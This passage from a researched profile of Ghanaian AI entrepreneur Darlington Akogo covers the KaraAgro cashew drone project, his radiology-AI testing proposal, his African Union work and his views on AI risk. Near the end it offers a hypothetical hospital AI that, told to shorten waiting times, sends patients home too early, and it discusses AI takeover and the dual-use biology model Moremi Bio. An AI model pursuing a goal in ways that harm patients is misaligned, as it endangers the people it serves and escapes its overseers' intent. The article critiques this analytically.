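The workshop paper argues that useful local AI first requires careful local data work. Before a network has anything to learn from, farmers have to explain which problems matter, someone has to photograph those problems where they occur, and a person who knows the crop has to decide what the pictures show. Cashew is a good example because, according to the team, there was no drone dataset for research on the crop before this one.

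That makes a strong practical case, but the experiments don't test it. The team could have tested it by training the same network on cashew images from another country, or on different numbers of Ghanaian images, and comparing the results on the same Ghanaian farms. Instead, its experiments mostly changed the network and the training settings. These also affected the scores, which ranged from 0.57 to 0.648 for YOLO v5X alone.

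The project also shows that local data can be necessary but not enough. All of the images came from Ghana, yet the model still confused disease with drought and poor soil. More precise labels or checks on the ground might help more than another six days of flying.

### The $102 million forecast

In August 2022, before the team had collected its first cashew image, Duhoe reported that the project could raise Ghana's annual cashew exports by an estimated $102.21 million. The article doesn't show the calculation, but the estimate is exactly 30% of $340.7 million, the value Duhoe gave for Ghana's raw cashew nut exports in 2020. Duhoe also reported that farmers lose an average of 30% of their crop to pests and disease.

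This calculation applies the loss to the wrong base. If farmers lose 30% of their crop, the exports come from the remaining 70%. The full crop would have been worth about $487 million, and the loss about $146 million. To gain $102.21 million, farmers would have to recover 70% of what pests and disease destroy, across every cashew farm in the country, without the price falling.

Even after a problem is found, the crop is saved only if someone identifies the pest, the farmer can afford a treatment, and the treatment works in time. The figure is best read as a rough estimate of how much money is at stake.

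No later source replaces it with a measured result. FAIR Forward's *Replication part (4)* (2026), a catalogue from GIZ's programme on open AI, offers the cashew data and model for reuse, and *Replication part (5)* (2026) lists the project among its key actions in Ghana. Neither reports a change in yield or income. TechCabal quotes higher yields and a 30% cut in farmers' costs, but that claim comes from Integrated Aerial Precision, a Nigerian drone company in the same article.

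To measure the effect, GIZ or the ministry could scan a random selection of farms and compare their harvests with those of unscanned farms over several seasons. They would also need to record what farmers did with the results, because a scan can raise yields only if the farmer acts on it.

### Who flies the drones, and who pays?

KaraAgro intended its software from the start for extension officers, the advisers who visit farms, and most farmers who benefit from it would never use it themselves. "The farmer does not have to be the user of the AI system," Akogo said. TechCabal reported in 2025 that the ministry and GIZ were using the company's tools, and that KaraAgro's team had travelled through all of Ghana's cashew-growing regions to train officers to fly drones and interpret the images.

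This arrangement makes sense for people who own neither a drone nor a computer, but it means the service depends on how many officers have a working drone and time to fly it. The article doesn't give the number of officers trained or farms scanned, and the ministry's own account of the work isn't available.

Drones remain scarce even for organised farmers. Citinewsroom reported that the agriculture minister, Eric Opoku, was giving five sets to the Peasant Farmers Association of Ghana, a national body. The report doesn't link these drones to KaraAgro.

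KaraAgro mainly serves medium-sized and large farms, which can pay for a scan. It often offers smallholders a lower price, with development agencies covering part of the cost. German public money paid for CADI AI's data and software, which anyone can download. Someone must still pay for the drone, the batteries and the officer's trip, so smallholders could lose access when a donor's project ends.

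Akogo hopes to remove some of these barriers with a small device that has two buttons, one to collect data and one to send it. In the longer term, he wants a lightweight robot that stays on the farm, finds problems and treats them without human help. The robot would have to identify the pest and choose a treatment, which CADI AI can't do.

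## What has he done in international bodies, and what does he say about AI's future and risks?

Akogo chairs an international group on AI in radiology. In 2019 he proposed that it create a common test for software like minoHealth's, but by September 2023 the group had not reported any test runs. He also helped write AI policy papers for the African Union's development agency, which are separate from the AI strategy the Union later adopted. In a 2022 interview, he was more worried about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own.

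### The radiology group

The Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health (FG-AI4H) set out to create a standard way of assessing medical AI. Two United Nations agencies ran it: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which sets technical standards, and the World Health Organization (WHO). According to ITU's *Focus Group on "Artificial Intelligence for Health"*, the group worked from July 2018 to September 2023, and anyone could take part for free. It had 24 topic groups, each for a different area of health, and produced 36 documents.

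In July 2023, the two agencies and the World Intellectual Property Organization launched the Global Initiative on AI for Health to succeed the focus group. The Initiative took over the focus group's work, including an open-source project to build a platform for assessing medical AI. Akogo still chaired the radiology group under the Initiative in August 2025, according to his DS-I Africa biography.

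His official title in the focus group was "topic driver". According to ITU's *AI4H use cases*, a driver guides the members as they write a document about testing AI in their field. Akogo held the post by January 2020, when he invited people to join his topic group in *Initial Call for topic group participation* (Akogo, 2020). He then edited the group's main document, *Topic Description Document for the Topic Group on AI for radiology* (Akogo, Appiah and colleagues, 2023). It lists 15 other contributors, from Ghana, the United States, Britain, Chile, Brazil and Peru. Three worked for minoHealth.

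The UNCTAD and ITU biographies exaggerate when they say he "leads the development of global regulations and standards" for AI in radiology. ITU classes the document as informative, which means it contains no mandatory rules.

Some of the group's members contributed experiments. A team at the University of Brasília tested how compressing X-rays to send them over a slow connection affects a COVID-19 detector. The detector was 94.76% accurate on uncompressed images and nearly as accurate on much smaller files, but accuracy fell noticeably once the compression ratio dropped below 0.10. Judy Wawira Gichoya of Emory University contributed a study in which AI could predict a patient's self-reported race from medical images alone, though doctors know of no feature in the images that reveals it. A model could therefore treat racial groups differently even if nobody gave it information about race.

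### The test he proposed

At the focus group's meeting in New Delhi in November 2019, Akogo presented his idea in *A Standardized Radiograph-Agnostic Framework and Platform For Evaluating AI Radiological Systems* (Akogo, 2019). "Radiograph-agnostic" means the same system could test software for any kind of X-ray or scan.

His main concern was that radiology software often works less well outside the hospitals whose images it was trained on. He cited a 2018 study by John Zech and colleagues of neural networks that detect pneumonia. The networks had an AUC-ROC of 0.93 to 0.94 on new images from the hospitals that supplied their training data, but only 0.75 to 0.89 on images from elsewhere. He also cited a review by Liu and colleagues of 31,587 studies of medical AI. Only 69 gave enough data to calculate accuracy, and only 25 of those had tested the software on outside images.

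Under his proposal, hospitals around the world would contribute images, and a panel of radiologists would check their quality and make sure they included difficult cases. A developer would register, download the test images, run its software on them and send back a file of answers. The platform would compare these with the correct answers, which the developer would never see.

The platform would give software separate scores for different areas, each broken down by sex and age group. For software from Ghana, the areas would be Ghana, West Africa, Africa and the world. This would reveal poor results for, say, older women in West Africa, even when the overall score was good.

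Radiologists would also read the test images, ideally with the radiologists and images coming from the same region. This would make the comparison more useful to a Ghanaian clinic, which needs to know how the software compares with the radiologists available to its patients. Akogo also wanted to use the comparison to help decide how much each system should be allowed to do on its own.

The design is open to cheating because only the answers are secret. A dishonest company could have radiologists read the images and submit their answers as the software's. Akogo chose this method so that companies wouldn't have to hand over their software. The NHS AI Lab, part of England's health service, protected companies differently when it tested COVID-19 software. As Akogo explains in the group's document, it ran each model on images the developer never saw, and the assessors had to keep the software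 confidential. This took 12 to 16 weeks and was free for developers. Cheating is harder with this method, but someone has to run every model.

The detailed scores would also need many images. If Akogo's platform divided the 21 positive cases in minoHealth's set of 561 Ghanaian X-rays by sex and four age groups, each group would average fewer than three cases. At the same rate of disease, the platform would need about 4,300 X-rays from Ghana alone to average 20 cases per group. Akogo allowed for this by letting the platform merge categories when it had too few images.

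He also planned to report plain accuracy, which can mislead when a disease is rare. On those 561 X-rays, software that cleared every patient would be 96% accurate but miss everyone who had the disease. Akogo and colleagues later pointed out this problem.

### Was the test adopted or built?

The group included the proposal in its document, which the focus group approved on 15 September 2023. That made it part of the group's guidance, but not a standard developers had to meet.

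There was no sign of a working platform at that point. Akogo and colleagues still called it a proposal and showed pictures of a prototype. Their results section contained only a note to insert reports of the test runs. The focus group closed two weeks later. The Global Initiative may have taken the idea further, but no available source describes a finished version.

The document includes minoHealth's 2022 comparison with radiologists under the label "audit trial". That study used images from three countries but only radiologists working in Ghana, so it didn't fully follow Akogo's plan to compare software with radiologists from the patients' own region.

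Akogo's two roles also conflict to some extent, because he edits guidance on testing radiology software while his company sells such software. Standards groups often need people from industry, who know the technology best, but an independent body should hold the test images and calculate the scores.

### His role in the African Union

According to his biographies, Akogo chaired the African Union's working group on the AI economy. This is hard to check, partly because two parts of the Union worked on AI strategies with nearly identical names.

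AUDA-NEPAD, the African Union's development agency, started drafting first. Its experts held writing workshops, beginning in Dakar in May 2022, according to its *Artificial Intelligence is at the core of discussions in Rwanda* (2023). The agency called the draft the "AU-AI Continental Strategy" and expected African leaders to launch it in January 2024. The work led to a white paper and a roadmap.

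Official documents confirm that Akogo took part. The white paper, AUDA-NEPAD's *Regulation and Responsible Adoption of AI in Africa* (2024), lists him among 27 AI experts and researchers. A draft of the roadmap, AUDA-NEPAD (2024), lists the same names under "Researchers". Neither list shows who led a working group. Neither the agency's report on the Rwanda workshop nor its *Artificial Intelligence Experts envision a transformative future for Africa* (2023), about a later workshop in Addis Ababa, mentions him.

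So the only evidence that he was chair comes from his biographies. The claim is plausible, since such lists often leave out people's roles. ITU's 2022 biography already listed him as "Lead" of the group while the drafting was under way.

The African Union Commission, the Union's executive branch, prepared the final strategy, the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), which the Union's Executive Council adopted in Accra in July 2024. The Commission set up a separate working group of member states and pan-African organisations to prepare it, according to the African Union. The strategy's acknowledgements name dozens of people, including three from AUDA-NEPAD, but not Akogo. They also include thanks to unnamed African experts, so he could have contributed.

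According to DS-I Africa's biography, he chaired the AI economy group "for the African Union, which created" the continental strategy. The official documents support only the reading that the Union created the strategy, though the biography's wording could easily be taken to mean that his group did.

None of these documents shows what the AI economy group wrote. Its work most likely went into the white paper's economic proposals. The biggest is a five-year, $100 million African Union AI Fund, with 70% for start-ups and 30% for research. AUDA-NEPAD also suggests tax cuts and simpler paperwork for small companies. Divided equally among the Union's 55 members, the fund would provide about $364,000 per country each year, far less than France's €1.5 billion investment in AI, which the white paper cites as an example to learn from.

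The adopted strategy also calls for support for start-ups and new ways to finance AI. Both ideas are common in AI strategies, so their inclusion doesn't show that Akogo's group influenced this one.

### Advisory posts

Akogo advises the International Development Innovation Alliance, a group of development agencies and foundations, on using new technology responsibly and adapting it to each country. The UNCTAD biography lists the Gates Foundation and GIZ among the alliance's members, and both have funded his companies' work.

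He also consults for the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Lab at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Kumasi, with the title "AI Lead". GIZ and Canada's International Development Research Centre fund the lab. Earlier, he co-chaired a group on digital health and AI that the University of Oxford set up with 13 partners, including minoHealth. His biographies are the main source for all three posts.

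### What he wants from AI in Africa

Akogo's argument for AI begins with the shortage of specialists that led him to found both companies. He told Kanterian (2022) in *Entretien avec Darlington Akogo, l'expert en IA* that people deserve good health care whatever their financial background.

He also told her that minoHealth aimed to provide 100 million "AI powered solutions" worldwide within three years. If one solution means one reading of a medical image, that would require about one reading every second, day and night. No available source shows that the company had come close by mid-2025.

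He wants Africans to build much of this technology themselves. According to its show notes, his Unlocking Africa interview covers training African AI talent and building trust in new technology. KaraAgro's crop images are an example of the local data he thinks AI needs.

At a business forum in Accra in June 2024, he argued that Ghana should work with development agencies to get more out of AI. Citi Newsroom reported that he wanted them to share knowledge, support research and agree on ethical standards.

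These two aims are in some tension. The Elephant points out that minoHealth relies on foreign funders such as the Gates Foundation while Ghana's government struggles with inflation and budget cuts. Foreign money can still produce something lasting, such as KaraAgro's crop images, but foreign funders also decide which projects go ahead. The proposed African Union fund would give founders a small alternative.

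Akogo told Kanterian that AI could create either a utopia or a dystopia, depending on what people do now. It could create abundance and give everyone a decent life, or it could worsen inequality and lead to autonomous weapons that cause "even more carnage". He therefore called for stronger global standards, regulation and ethics.

His most concrete proposal for regulating medical AI is the radiology test, which would show whether software works but not who is responsible for its mistakes. Akogo and colleagues ask whether the responsibility should fall on the developer, the radiologist who used the software or the hospital that bought it. They also ask whether patients should share the profits from software trained on their images. They leave both questions open, though both matter to a company that collects X-rays from Ghanaian hospitals.

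### A "Health-first AGI"

minoHealth's long-term goal is much bigger than software that helps with X-rays. In its report on Moremi AI, minoHealth AI Labs describes its models as a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. The company wants to start with health. It believes that a single system could eventually outperform humans at all or most medical tasks and work "without much human supervision".

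The same report describes the current models as "supportive tools rather than autonomous decision-makers", and Moremi AI's poor scores on chest X-rays support that description. The earlier statement is about the future, so the two are consistent.

It is difficult to decide when a system is ready to move from one role to the other. Akogo's 2019 proposal partly addresses this by comparing each system with radiologists to determine how independently it could work. But his test covers only classifying images. A system that also chooses treatments would need trials that measure patient outcomes.

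### Misuse and loss of control

Akogo told Kanterian that the more realistic danger was people abusing AI, "intentionally or unintentionally". His company's biology work has since made this danger directly relevant to him. Moremi Bio, the sister model to Moremi AI, is meant for biology and drug research. Such research is often dual use, meaning the same tool can be used for good or harm.

minoHealth AI Labs reported that it had removed a hazardous capability from the public version of Moremi Bio. In a preprint from May 2025, Akogo and his co-authors warned that models of this kind could help people design toxic agents, and they called for safeguards and governance. Their evidence came entirely from computer predictions. A prediction that something is toxic doesn't show that anyone could make it or use it as a weapon.

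Removing a capability works best while the company controls who can use the model and how. The Elephant reports that Akogo wants his "digital doctor" to be open source, which could make it cheaper for hospitals. Open-sourcing a biology model would be riskier, because people could modify their copies and the company couldn't take them back. minoHealth could avoid this problem with different release policies for its medical and biological models.

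Kanterian also asked Akogo about Elon Musk's fear that AI will become more intelligent than humans and act without their input. Akogo replied that AI lacks the consciousness to act on its own, and that most arguments about AI taking over come from science fiction. He said that conscious AI might be decades away and that nobody could know whether it would be good or bad. If it were bad, he said, people would have to defend themselves as they would against hostile aliens. He joked about AI with values of its own, saying "May God Be With Us, LOL."

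He also rejected Musk's suggestion that connecting human brains to computers would help. He said that if an AI were taking over, a brain implant would only give it a way to control the person.

That is a good objection to implants, but his broader argument depends too much on consciousness. A system can do harm without being conscious if it has a badly chosen goal and the ability to act on it. For example, a hospital system told to shorten waiting times might send patients home too early. Akogo might call this unintentional abuse, which he does take seriously. But it is also a small-scale example of losing control, and it would be more likely with a medical AI that has little supervision.

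Akogo gave this interview in June 2022, five months before the release of ChatGPT, and his views may have changed since then. The available sources contain no later statement from him about superintelligence or loss of control, and no opinion about pausing AI development.
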